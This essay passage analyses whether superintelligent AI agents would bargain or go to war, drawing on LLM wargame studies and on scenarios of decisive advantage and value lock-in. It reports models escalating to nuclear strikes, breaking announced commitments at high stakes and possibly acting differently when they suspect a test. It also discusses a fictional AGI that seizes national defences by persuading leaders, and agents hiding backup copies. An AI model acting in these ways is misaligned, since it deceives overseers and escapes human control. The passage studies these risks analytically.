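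An agent can be unsure what is right and still make extreme demands. Gloor (2020), in *Metaethical Fanaticism (Dialogue)*, imagines a man called Bob who has built a safe, helpful superintelligence and asks it to do whatever is objectively good. He means moral facts that cannot be explained in terms of anyone's wishes, including what he would want after long reflection. The AI replies that it considers this idea meaningless and puts the chance that it is wrong, in a way that would matter to Bob, at 0.2%. Bob wants it to go ahead anyway, because he doesn't care what happens in the other 99.8% of cases. The AI warns that it might use up most of the universe's resources on further inquiry, and might end up maximising something like complexity or entropy.

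Gloor uses "metaethical fanaticism" to mean making the pursuit of this kind of moral truth a fixed goal in life. Bob, a character in Gloor's dialogue, is almost completely uncertain about what is good and doesn't threaten anyone's opinions. But an agent like him would be hard to compromise with, because it would want nearly everything for its research and would see little value in what an antirealist rival did with its share. Gloor wrote the dialogue as a warning against such extreme commitment, and agrees that it does not refute more moderate versions. One reader who leans towards a moderate version suggested that humanity should keep its options open for some decades or centuries while it tries to find out whether moral realism is true, which is an argument for avoiding war.

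Antirealists can restrain themselves for similar reasons. Someone who thinks morality depends on what people would value after reflection may be unsure what they would value, and Gloor thinks there are strong arguments for reflection even if moral realism is false. The restraint comes from an agent's doubts about its own values, which both realists and antirealists can have.

### Antirealists who fight

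Giving up on moral truth doesn't guarantee peace either. In his 1918 essay *Natural Law*, available online from Teaching American History, US Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued against lawyers who believed in universal principles of justice. The essay opens with a knight who must fight anyone who won't admit that his lady is the best that God ever made. Holmes thinks philosophers who try to prove that truth is absolute share the knight's demand for the superlative.

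Holmes gives up that demand without becoming a pacifist. He thinks people's deepest preferences come largely from early associations, so argument can't change them, just as it can't make a man like a glass of beer. When these preferences differ enough, he says, "we try to kill the other man rather than let him have his way." He adds that we can do this while admitting that, as far as anyone can tell, the other man's grounds are as good as ours.

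He also recalls that when he was young he called truth the "majority vote of that nation that could lick all others". He still thought this partly correct, because people test their beliefs against what a present or imagined future majority would accept, and he expected opinion about the First World War to depend a good deal on who won. But someone who admits that his enemy's grounds are as good as his own does not expect victory to make his own grounds any better.

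Holmes concludes too quickly that people who can't persuade each other will resort to killing. They can still trade. For example, a man who will never like beer might happily swap his for wine.

The forum post *Response to nostalgebraist* answers a blogger's description of a soldier who knows he would be fighting for the other side if he had been born there. Since this soldier has no argument to offer the enemy, he can only shoot. The post's writer accepts this picture. He says that he would value pain if he had been born a sadist, but he wasn't, so he will oppose the sadists' goals as firmly as he can, though he doesn't want to kill them. He also expects advanced AIs with no kindness at all to cooperate well, as companies do when they use contracts, collateral and audited accounts. But companies have courts to enforce their contracts, and the post notes that in countries where people trust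 contracts less, business partners rely more on personal acquaintance.

Conflicts of preference may be easier to settle by trade, because an agent that merely wants something has no reason to feel guilty about accepting half of it, so its c is 0 in the model above. But antirealists have this advantage only if they have no rules against compromise, and antirealism allows such rules. An expressivist, who thinks moral statements voice attitudes, could unconditionally oppose letting a certain rival exist.

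### The shape of the goals

An agent's goals also affect how much it will concede, whether or not it believes they are moral truths. The table lists the shares for A that both agents would prefer to war, using the odds and losses from the metal example.

| What the agents want | Shares for A that avoid war |
|---|---|
| Each gains steadily from every extra unit | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| Each is fully satisfied with 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.92 |
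| A cares only that B gets nothing, and B gains steadily | None |
| A wants to punish B, B dreads it equally, and both also gain steadily | 0.80 to 1.00 |

Agents that are satisfied with little have the least to fight over. If each needs only a fifth of the metal, any share for A between 0.20 and 0.80 gives both of them everything they want. They will accept somewhat less than they need, because a war might leave them with nothing. But such an agent might still try to take more for protection if it had a greedy neighbour and no treaty it could trust.

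Agents that gain from every extra unit of metal can still agree to divide it, but each always has a use for its rival's share, so peace depends on war remaining risky and destructive.

Two agents may be unable to divide territory at all if one of them wants to prevent something from existing anywhere. If A cares only that staplers never exist, one stapler factory is as bad as a thousand, and no border will satisfy it. Althaus and his co-authors borrow a related distinction from William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, between values that can be satisfied with the same resources and values that can't. People who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom could build one society that was both blissful and wise. Nazis who wanted to eliminate all Jews could not have shared any society with them.

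Punishment is more complicated. In the table, punishing B after a victory is worth 0.5 to A, and A has a 60% chance of winning, so A demands an extra 0.30 to spare B. B fears the punishment enough to give up all the metal to avoid it, so the two can still make a deal, though it is close to extortion. If B didn't mind being punished, it would concede no more than 0.75 and they would fight. If punishing B were worth more than about 0.83 to A, A would prefer war even if B offered all the metal.

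Some people seem to have goals of this kind. Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the 1,084 who met their criteria. They counted people who met all three of these conditions: they agreed that humanity should create a hell if none existed, said that the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. These people made up 11–14% of those analysed in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. They warn that answers to such abstract questions are unreliable and that their online samples did not represent whole countries. Still, China's high figure suggests that people can want eternal punishment without being religious.

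The shape of an agent's goals affects the scope for compromise more than its metaethics does. A paperclip maximiser that came to believe paperclips were objectively good would still demand half of the metal, provided it neither doubted this belief nor adopted a rule against compromise. Changing its goal but not its metaethics could widen the range of possible deals to cover most of the metal, or eliminate that range.

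Metaethical belief can still affect war indirectly, by changing what an agent wants. Althaus and his co-authors cite Carl Shulman for the view that moral preferences tend to demand more resources than selfish ones. They expect that most people would be content with a galaxy or two for themselves, whereas a utilitarian regards every distant unsettled galaxy as a waste. In a later comment, Althaus adds that once resources are abundant, disagreements may be much more about ultimate values than about practical questions such as how to create jobs. If so, an agent that pursued moral goals instead of its own comfort would have more reasons to fight, even if those goals were benevolent.

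## What current AI systems do in simulated crises and bargaining games

No superintelligent agent exists yet, so nobody can observe whether two of them would settle or fight. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers put large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries or had them play simple games for points. The models in these experiments follow goals set by written instructions rather than fighting for values of their own, and they lose nothing when their simulated country is destroyed.

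### Eight nations run by one model

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight AI-run nations interacting over 14 simulated days. In each simulation, the same model ran all eight nations. The study compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. Each day the nations could exchange messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ranged from trade agreements and disarmament to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes.

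The researchers scored each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, even in a scenario that began without any attack, where GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to about 26. None showed a statistically significant move towards peace later. The nations also kept building up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed, which would have made them more politically stable.

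Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in the peaceful scenario. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one in any scenario. For the version of GPT-4 without safety training, the figure was about 7%, and in one case the stated reason was "We have it! Let's use it." Both versions of GPT-4 presumably contained much the same knowledge about war, so the gap probably reflects a difference in training more than in intelligence.

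Even the peaceful scenario contained some conflict, because the instructions described some nations as wanting to change the world order and others as wanting to keep it. The simulation also had no human players to set a standard for caution.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compares language models with human experts in a fictional crisis, in which a US aircraft carrier group meets a large number of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. Teams drawn from 107 national security experts chose a response, and language models simulated such teams in separate runs. The instructions put the lives of US service members first, then the safety of the ships, then avoiding escalation with China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', and they changed considerably when the researchers altered the scenario. But the experts were also only playing a game, and officials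 in a real crisis might be more careful than either group.

### Nuclear crises between newer models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set newer models against each other as leaders of two nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose what they would actually do. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

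In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which in this simulation meant strikes on military targets. In 76%, escalation reached threats of strategic attack, such as destroying cities. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that a simulated accident turned into all-out war. Any move at the nuclear level had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

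No model made a concession in any game, although eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return all forces to their original positions, which accounted for 6.9% of moves. Threats had little effect, and after a move at the nuclear level, the opponent reduced its aggression only 25% of the time.

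#### What deadlines changed

Some scenarios were open-ended, with only a general limit of 40 turns, and others had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games and lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

In one of these games, the two sides competed for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

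Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of its six games with a deadline. Overall, it predicted its opponents' moves more accurately than the other two models did. Yet in one game, when it was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12, it mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness and lost when GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Superintelligent agents might predict each other far better, but they could still misjudge a rival that abandons its past behaviour as time runs out.

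Payne acknowledges that the deadlines may not be the only cause of the escalation. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, and some included warnings that the enemy was about to strike first or overthrow the player's government. A model might have escalated because of those threats even without a deadline.

#### Why nobody conceded

Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models may expect any concession to ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules rewarded aggression. One side's territorial gain was always the other's loss, and the side that took the more aggressive action usually gained territory. Fighting wore down both armies, but only territory counted toward the final score.

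In the bargaining model, the range of deals that both sides prefer to war is as wide as their combined losses from fighting. If neither side's score falls when its army and cities are destroyed, those losses are zero and the range disappears. The players in Payne's game also had no way to sign a binding treaty. A model that refused to concede anything may therefore have been playing well, and its refusal is weak evidence of what it would do if a deal could leave both sides better off.

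A LessWrong critique, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, makes a similar complaint about the link between aggression and winning. It also objects to news coverage that portrayed the models as eager to destroy the world, because in over 95% of the games they did not deliberately attack population centres.

The rules can't explain everything, because some models behaved very differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, the game ran for the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. One side finished ahead by about a tenth of the margin needed for outright victory. This was the closest any game in the tournament came to a peaceful settlement. When Claude played itself, the two sides used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and the game was over by turn 7.

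### Whether newer models are more warlike

Two experiments measured nuclear use by AI models differently, one as a share of actions and the other as a share of games. In a peaceful scenario that Rivera and colleagues tested in 2024, nuclear attacks were 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions, while Payne's models used nuclear weapons in 95% of their games. Eight nations took hundreds of actions in each run of the 2024 scenario, so 0.2% came to an average of 1.2 nuclear attacks per run. GPT-3.5 might also look alarming if its nuclear use were counted by game. The two experiments also had different rules, and only Payne's gave the players a contest to win.

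A clearer change is that the newer models followed recognisable strategies, whereas Rivera and colleagues saw sudden jumps in violence that they could not predict. In Payne's games, Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, which built trust, but often went further than announced once it began making nuclear moves. An agent that builds trust at low stakes and then breaks it at high stakes would be a dangerous partner in a treaty that nobody could enforce.

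Newer models can also be fairly peaceful. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a wargame in which AI players controlled two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The designers first let the players set their own aims, and the two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The designers then gave one side, Red, some tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In a third version, the designers instructed Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear war followed.

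The designers ran each version only a few times. They also let players describe their moves freely instead of picking from a menu, and they don't know whether this or the lack of assigned goals explains why their early results differ from Payne's. The third version is closest to the claim about superintelligent agents, which would have opposed goals from the start, but an instruction to settle a dispute on one's own terms leaves little room for compromise. An agent that wanted as much metal as possible would accept 60% of it if it expected to get less through war.

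### How much the wording matters

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as advisers to a country in 76 possible nuclear crises. Each model answered every version of a question five times. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of those GLM answers recommended threats rather than use. Gemini recommended no escalation most often, in 58% of its answers, but it also recommended a nuclear strike most often, in 1.9%.

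These rates are well below what Payne's results might suggest, even though GPT-5.2 was tested in both experiments. The models in the benchmark gave a single piece of advice and had no opponent. A model that would refuse to start a nuclear war on the first turn might still escalate to one after ten turns of retaliation.

The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear threats or attacks most often when advising North Korea. Three models recommended them more often when the researchers added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which reports that some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

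More recent models show the same sensitivity. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, played out a simulated dispute over Greenland's sovereignty. All eight escalated more often when the prompt primed them to think about coercion.

If a few sentences can change how often a model recommends a nuclear threat, its answers don't reveal a settled attitude to war. An agent with firm goals might be much more consistent, but these experiments give little basis for predicting whether it would be willing to compromise.

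### Cooperation in repeated games

Crisis games focus on conflict, so they may give a model little chance to show that it is willing to cooperate. Repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma test this more directly. Suppose two players get 3 points each in a round if both cooperate and 1 each if both betray, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. If each player responds to a betrayal by betraying in every later round, the first to betray gains 2 points immediately but loses 2 in each round that follows. Cooperation is then at least as good as betrayal whenever the chance of another round is 50% or more. Betrayal can't be punished later if both players know the round is the last, which may be partly why deadlines matter so much.

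Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros held tournaments of this kind in 2025 and collected nearly 32,000 decisions by language models. In Payne's summary, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that betrayed it. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which was disastrous among hostile players. Anthropic's Claude adapted to its opponents. The models' explanations showed that they considered how their opponents played and how long the game might last.

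These were all leading models of their time, yet they differed greatly in how much they cooperated. Greater capability therefore doesn't seem to lead every model to the same policy, though it may help a model identify when cooperation would benefit it. The results also show that a cooperative agent needs some protection against exploitation.

However, a prisoner's dilemma is a poor substitute for negotiation, because players only choose whether to cooperate or betray and don't have to agree on how to divide a prize. The basic game also doesn't let them read each other's code or make binding promises, the abilities that might make superintelligent agents better than humans at keeping the peace.

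Evidence from outside such games also suggests that AI agents can cooperate as well as compete. In August 2026 the research organisation METR reported that many AI agents had coordinated during a break-in at the company Hugging Face.

### Playing a part

A language model that leads a fictional country may be imitating leaders in history books and thrillers. Payne's instructions encouraged this by giving each leader a personality. One was cautious and intellectual, and the other was unpredictable, dramatic and comfortable with risk. Each model played both leaders and kept much of its own style in each role, so the assigned personalities don't account for all the aggression, but they make it hard to tell how much came from the model.

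Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models' training data may partly explain the escalation. Scholars of international relations write more about how countries escalate than about how they de-escalate, and a model trained on their work could learn that crises normally get worse. The researchers present this as a hypothesis that needs testing. If it is correct, a superintelligence that had learned to reason about war for itself might not share the bias toward escalation.

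The models may also have recognised that nothing was at stake. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and didn't mention a simulation, but the models may not have believed it. In one of Payne's games, Claude justified a bold move by noting that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". A president in a real crisis would not call it a scenario. A model that recognises an exercise might use nuclear weapons much more readily than it would if it thought they were real. It might also act more peacefully because it suspects that researchers are checking whether it is safe.

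Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that when language models both choose the moves and decide the results in open-ended wargames, their wording shapes what the players attempt and what happens in the game. In the experiment by Rivera and colleagues, for instance, GPT-3.5 wrote the daily summary of consequences that every nation then responded to. Matlin thinks such games can help expose failures in AI systems, but should not inform military planning or policy unless someone has made a case for their safety that others can check.

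### What would change the estimate

The crisis games are weak evidence about whether superintelligent agents would settle. When aggression gains territory and destruction doesn't affect the score, people would predict escalation whether they expect such agents to make peace or to fight. Experiments would be more informative if war lowered both players' scores and the players could agree to divide what they were fighting over.

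Researchers could have two models play the two agents in the metal example. They could begin with a game in which both models know each side's odds of winning a war and the losses it would cause, and a referee enforces any treaty they sign. They could then hide one side's strength, remove the referee or add a deadline, and repeat each version with weaker and stronger models.

The case that superintelligent agents would settle rather than fight would be stronger if more capable models reached deals more often, especially when they had secrets and no referee. The result would need to hold if the game's wording or language changed, and it would be stronger evidence if the models had pursued their goals for a long time instead of receiving them just before the game. If the models reached deals only when there was a referee, the forecast would depend mostly on whether superintelligent agents could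 build a substitute for one.

The most worrying result would be if highly capable models kept fighting in the easiest version, where they know the odds and can rely on any treaty. Under bargaining theory, they should settle there unless they like risk, want to harm each other or object to compromise itself. If the researchers ruled out those motives and the models still fought, greater intelligence would be a much weaker reason to expect peace.

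## Whether a war would have one winner and whether its values would last

Suppose bargaining fails and several superintelligent agents go to war. The claim then holds only if one of them wins so decisively that no rival can resist or undo its choices. Most victories in human wars have not been that decisive. Germany, for example, lost the First World War in 1918 but was strong enough to start another war 21 years later.

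A war between superintelligent agents could end in at least four ways:

- One agent destroys its rivals, or controls them too closely for them to recover.
- Neither side can defeat the other, and they remain in a stalemate.
- The agents stop fighting and divide what is left.
- They ruin each other, so that neither can decide what happens next.

Only the first of these is a decisive victory. If two agents ruined each other, a third that had stayed out of the war might take over everything without having beaten anyone.

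### What would help one agent win outright

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead big enough for complete world domination. An agent with such a lead might use it to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

Whether a head start becomes a decisive advantage depends on how fast the agents grow. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* considers a space colony of a million tonnes that builds more of itself. If it doubled in size every month, it could take the planet Mercury apart in about four years, ignoring problems such as waste heat. If two agents grew at that rate and one started six months earlier, it would stay 64 times as large as the other while both had room to grow. If doubling took a year, the same head start would make it only about 1.4 times as large.

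A war would also be more likely to have one winner if an agent could disable its rival before the rival could respond. Software agents may be more vulnerable to such an attack than armies are. If every copy of an agent runs the same code, a single flaw could let an attacker shut down all the copies at once, or take them over and use their machines.

A rival is easiest to stop before it exists. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) imagines an AGI in Berkeley that learns in 2028 that a competitor is about to emerge in Beijing. He expects it to do whatever it takes to eliminate the competitor. That would leave a single agent in charge, but the first step of the claim, that superintelligent agents would fight wars, would fail because there would never have been two of them.

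The wars that happen may be more decisive than a war between two agents picked at random would be. An agent that thinks it can disarm its rival in one blow expects to lose little by fighting, so it has less reason to sign a treaty. Two agents that each expect a long, ruinous war have much more to gain from a deal. But a commitment race could still start a war between equals, and that war might have no winner.

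### What would keep its rivals alive

Digital agents can make backups. Suppose an agent has hidden 100 copies of itself, and an attacker has a 99% chance of finding and destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker destroys all of them only about 37% of the time. With 1,000 copies, the figure falls to about 0.004%. The copies would be much less useful if they all shared a flaw, because an attack that worked on one would probably work on the rest.

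Even if a copy of the losing agent survived on a hidden chip, it couldn't resist anyone until it controlled factories and power stations. A winner that watched all of these could keep the copy helpless. But the winner would have to keep watching, because it could never be certain that it had found the last copy.

Retaliation is a more immediate obstacle. An agent could place weapons where a first strike would miss them and set them to fire if they stopped receiving its signal. The attacker might then destroy its rival and still lose most of what it was fighting for. Two agents of nearly equal strength could both prepare this way, which would make it unlikely that either could win without heavy losses.

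Zweibelson opens his article with a fictional war between an American and a Chinese AGI. OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026, and China follows in 2027, partly by theft. American policy forbids any AGI to harm a human being. On 27 May 2030, the American system takes full control of the country's defences after persuading American leaders that nothing else can stop a Chinese attack. Within 12 hours, the Chinese system judges the threat to be close to 100% and responds. The two systems destroy each other without directly harming anyone, but within hours almost all advanced technology stops working. Humanity is left with roughly seventeenth-century technology, and neither side is sure who might have won.

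The story shows how a sudden shift in power could start a war that nobody wins. There is no winner because Zweibelson chose an ending in which both attacks succeed and neither system keeps a copy that can rebuild. If one system had kept such a copy, it would have won, but the people in the story might be just as confused. Human uncertainty about who won is therefore weak evidence that nobody did.

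### Sabotaging the leader

Rivals might act before anyone gains a decisive advantage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that if one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, other states would sabotage the attempt. They could begin by spying and covertly interfering with the training of AI systems. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on power supplies or bomb data centres.

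Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other even after being attacked. They think AI powers are already in roughly this position, and they recommend making it more stable through steps such as building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance how each side would respond. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) likewise expects that major powers "will not sit idly by" if they think an adversary is developing technology that could give it such an advantage.

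The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited because a government can retaliate after a nuclear attack, which would be obvious, but has to sabotage an AI project before it succeeds, and may not know when that will be. If a rival took the lead through better algorithms, it might not need any new buildings that satellites could photograph. Other governments would then have to choose between acting on poor evidence and acting too late.

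Sabotage may also only delay the leader, whose researchers would keep their knowledge and could start again in a bunker or divide the work among many sites. Bombing another country's data centres could start a major war. Zweibelson thinks some states might even consider a nuclear first strike, because the leader may be vulnerable only just before it can use its new system.

Even imperfect sabotage would make a quiet, unopposed lead less likely. If rivals kept slowing the leader down, several superintelligent agents of similar strength might appear at about the same time. This would make war between them more likely but a decisive victory less likely.

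### Attack and defence in space

If the agents survived long enough to leave Earth, distance would affect who could win. Experts already disagree about whether war in Earth orbit favours attack or defence. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, argues that better weapons, more mobile spacecraft and better tracking favour the attacker. Townsend, in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, argues that the general belief that attack dominates in orbit is mistaken and pushes states into self-defeating policies. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine is making space a defensive domain* argues that networks of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance towards defence. An attacker could once blind an enemy by destroying a few large satellites, but now it would have to destroy many small ones.

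There is a similar disagreement about wars between planets. Branwen (2009), in *Colder wars*, thinks they would favour surprise attacks, for example with asteroids, because the victim might not see the asteroid coming or know whom to blame afterwards. A commenter on *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation* thinks defence is easier, because an approaching fleet would be visible for days or months. An attacker would want its fleet hidden and fast, but reaching high speed takes a lot of energy. The commenter allows that weapons travelling near the speed of light might be unstoppable.

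#### Wars between galaxies

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), Millidge imagines a much larger war between two civilisations that each control the energy of a whole galaxy. One is in the Milky Way and the other is in Andromeda, about 2.5 million light years away. He assumes known physics holds, so nothing travels faster than light. He leaves out spying, hacking and persuasion, though he suspects advanced AI civilisations could defend themselves well against hacking.

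The attacker's first weapon is a laser powered by many stars. Millidge thinks it could direct about 10³⁵ watts at a target a few hundred kilometres across. Blowing Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the beam would do it in about a thousandth of a second. Millidge gives 10 microseconds, but that doesn't follow from his figures. People on Earth would have no warning, because nothing could reach them before the beam did.

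Millidge mentions openings thousands of kilometres wide for such a narrow beam. But all beams spread, so focusing visible light on a 300-kilometre target in Andromeda would need a source roughly 40 million kilometres wide. A civilisation could still build one by placing many smaller lasers around a star and firing them together.

Aiming is a bigger problem. The attacker sees its target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit, but a space habitat could change course. If it altered its speed by 1 kilometre per second in an unknown direction, it could be anywhere within about 17 light years of its expected position when the beam arrived. A beam wide enough to cover that area would deliver only about 1 watt per square metre, less than a thousandth of the intensity of sunlight at Earth.

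The attacker could instead send self-steering missiles. At 90% of the speed of light, each kilogram would hit with the energy of about 28 megatons of TNT. But light from the launch would arrive about 280,000 years before the missile, which could warn the defender. At 99% of the speed of light, the warning would still be up to 25,000 years. The defender would only need to deflect the missile. A sideways push of 1 metre per second, a year before impact, would make it miss by more than 30,000 kilometres unless it corrected its course. Lasers could give it that push and blind its sensors, and the missile would have limited fuel for steering.

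Invasion ships would have to slow down as they approached, with their engines pointed at the defender and visible for thousands of years. The few ships that got through would face an enemy with factories close by, while their own reinforcements were millions of years away.

Millidge concludes that a prepared defender would need far less energy than its attacker, so he expects galaxies to stay with whoever settled them first. Even a paperclip maximiser would leave its neighbours alone, because it would use more resources in the war than it could gain from the conquered galaxy. He makes exceptions for attackers that hate their rivals enough to accept the loss, and for young civilisations that still keep everything around their stars.

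#### Why the early war matters more

Agents built on Earth would start in the same galaxy, where Millidge thinks attack and defence are much more evenly matched than across millions of light years. If two agents live around stars 10 light years apart, each sees the other as it was 10 years ago, and any beam it fires takes another 10 years to arrive. The habitat that changed its speed by 1 kilometre per second would be within about four times the Earth-Sun distance of its expected position, a far smaller area to search. Two agents on one planet could watch each other almost continuously.

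A war soon after the agents appeared would be more likely to have one winner than a war after they had spread out. If they avoided fighting until each had a galaxy, each would probably keep its galaxy. Millidge expects short wars early in a galaxy's settlement, when two groups arrive at about the same time.

*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that at the limits of technology, destruction will beat any defence. It points out that people created today's countries over thousands of years, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. One of its main examples is a self-replicating machine that spreads from star to star and fires lasers at any civilisation it finds. It rates such machines as certainly possible and gives them a 75% chance of ending a galactic civilisation if released.

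Another example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the lowest energy state of space. If it can happen, it would create a bubble that expands at the speed of light and tears apart all matter in its path. The essay gives a 50% chance that it is possible. These are one person's guesses about unsettled physics, and Millidge rules out such surprises from the start.

Even if the essay is right, a war might not have a single winner. An agent that triggered vacuum decay would destroy itself along with its enemy, so the threat could deter a war, but using the weapon would leave no one in charge. A war has one winner only if the attacker can destroy its rival and survive retaliation.

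### How a winner could make its values last

Human victors eventually die, and their successors often want something different. Digital agents might avoid this. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursued fixed goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Such institutions could bring about value lock-in, in which one set of values governs the future for a very long time and nobody can dislodge it.

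First, the winner has to record its goals in enough detail. A written constitution leaves later readers to argue about what its writers meant. The winner could avoid some of these arguments by storing a complete copy of a mind that understood the goals. If a hard case came up a million years later, the winner's successors could run the stored mind and ask it.

Second, the record has to survive damage. Digital error correction stores information more than once and repairs any copy that differs from the others. Suppose each copy of one digit has a 1% chance of being wrong when the agent checks it, and the errors are independent. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 checks. With five, it is wrong about once in 100,000, and with 15, less than once in a trillion. Copies on different planets would also protect the record from local disasters.

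Third, somebody has to act on the recorded goals. The winner could fill its government, police and army with copies of one system, and these copies would not age or retire. They could inspect each other, and if one copy's goals changed, the others could replace it with a copy of the original.

These measures would keep the institution stable unless a worldwide catastrophe or an intelligent opponent disrupted it. The last requirement is therefore that no outside rival is strong enough to disrupt it. A decisive victory would remove the rivals that existed during the war, and the winner could watch for new ones.

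In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, admits that his main treatment of lock-in was not very thorough and notes that the blog Overcoming Bias criticised him on this point. He still thinks a mostly digital society could be stable for billions of years. He adds that some government might become more willing to prevent further change if advanced technology gave it much more control and left less to improve.

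### What could change the values later

The winner could store its goal perfectly and still end up pursuing something else. If it wanted paperclips and later learned to build things out of an unfamiliar kind of matter, it would have to decide whether an object made of it counted as a paperclip. It could ask a stored copy of its original mind, but the copy might need a long education to understand the question, and that education could change what it thought.

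Keeping values fixed would be harder with present AI systems, because developers can't identify a separate part of a language model that contains its goals. A winner could freeze the whole system, but then the system couldn't learn. If the winner let the system learn, it would need a way to tell harmless learning from a change in values.

#### Division among the winner's copies

Copies of the winner could turn against each other, especially if each cared more about its own survival than about a shared outcome. Distance would make this hard to prevent. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a reply to a message sent from one edge to the other would take 200,000 years to arrive. A colony whose values had changed could arm itself long before the rest of the civilisation found out. The winner could send copies of its police with every colony, but if the police had the same flaw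 as the colonists, they might change in the same way.

Safety also conflicts with unity. Millidge advises a civilisation that fears attack to scatter its people and machines across its galaxy. He notes that this slows communication and prevents the civilisation from building the fastest and most powerful minds, which need to be compact. It would also make it harder for the winner to check that all its parts still wanted the same thing. Millidge avoids this problem by assuming that each civilisation is fairly unified and constantly corrects its errors, which is close to assuming that lock-in works.

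#### A change of mind

The winner might not want to make its values permanent. If it was unsure what was right, it could lock in a method of reflection instead of an answer. It could then spend a million years thinking and give up some of the aims it had fought for, even though nobody had dislodged it.

#### New rivals

The distances that protect a winner in one galaxy would also protect civilisations in others. If Millidge is right about defence, the winner of a war on Earth could probably hold its own region for a very long time but could not impose its values on a mature civilisation in another galaxy. Values would then be locked in only regionally, and might differ between galaxies.

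*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that even this much stability is unlikely, because a galaxy full of independent settlements would have too many possible sources of disaster. Suppose 100,000 settlements each have a one-in-a-million chance per century of releasing something that ends the whole civilisation. The chance that at least one does is about 10% in one century and over 99% in 50 centuries.

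The calculation assumes that the danger never falls. If it began at 10% and halved every century, the chance that disaster would ever happen would be only about 19%. A single winner could reduce the danger by closely supervising its settlements, so the essay's argument applies more strongly to a galaxy of independent settlements than to a successful lock-in. A comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggests that if probes flew apart at nearly the speed of light, some could escape any disaster. In static space, a bubble expanding at the speed of light would eventually catch every slower probe. But the universe is expanding, and after perhaps 100 to 150 billion years, distant groups of galaxies will be unable to affect each other.

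#### Competition that never stops

Competition between AI systems before a war could shape their values, and it might continue after one agent had won. An agent that insists on exact copies of its values has to check every successor carefully, so it can't build them as fast or experiment as much as an agent that accepts successors that roughly resemble it.

Suppose half of the winner's colonies check carefully for changes in their values and grow by 9% in each round of expansion, while the other half take more risks and grow by 10%. After 500 rounds, the risk-takers would be almost 100 times as large as the careful colonies, and their values would have had more opportunity to change. Most of the civilisation would consist of colonies that cared less about preserving the winner's original values.

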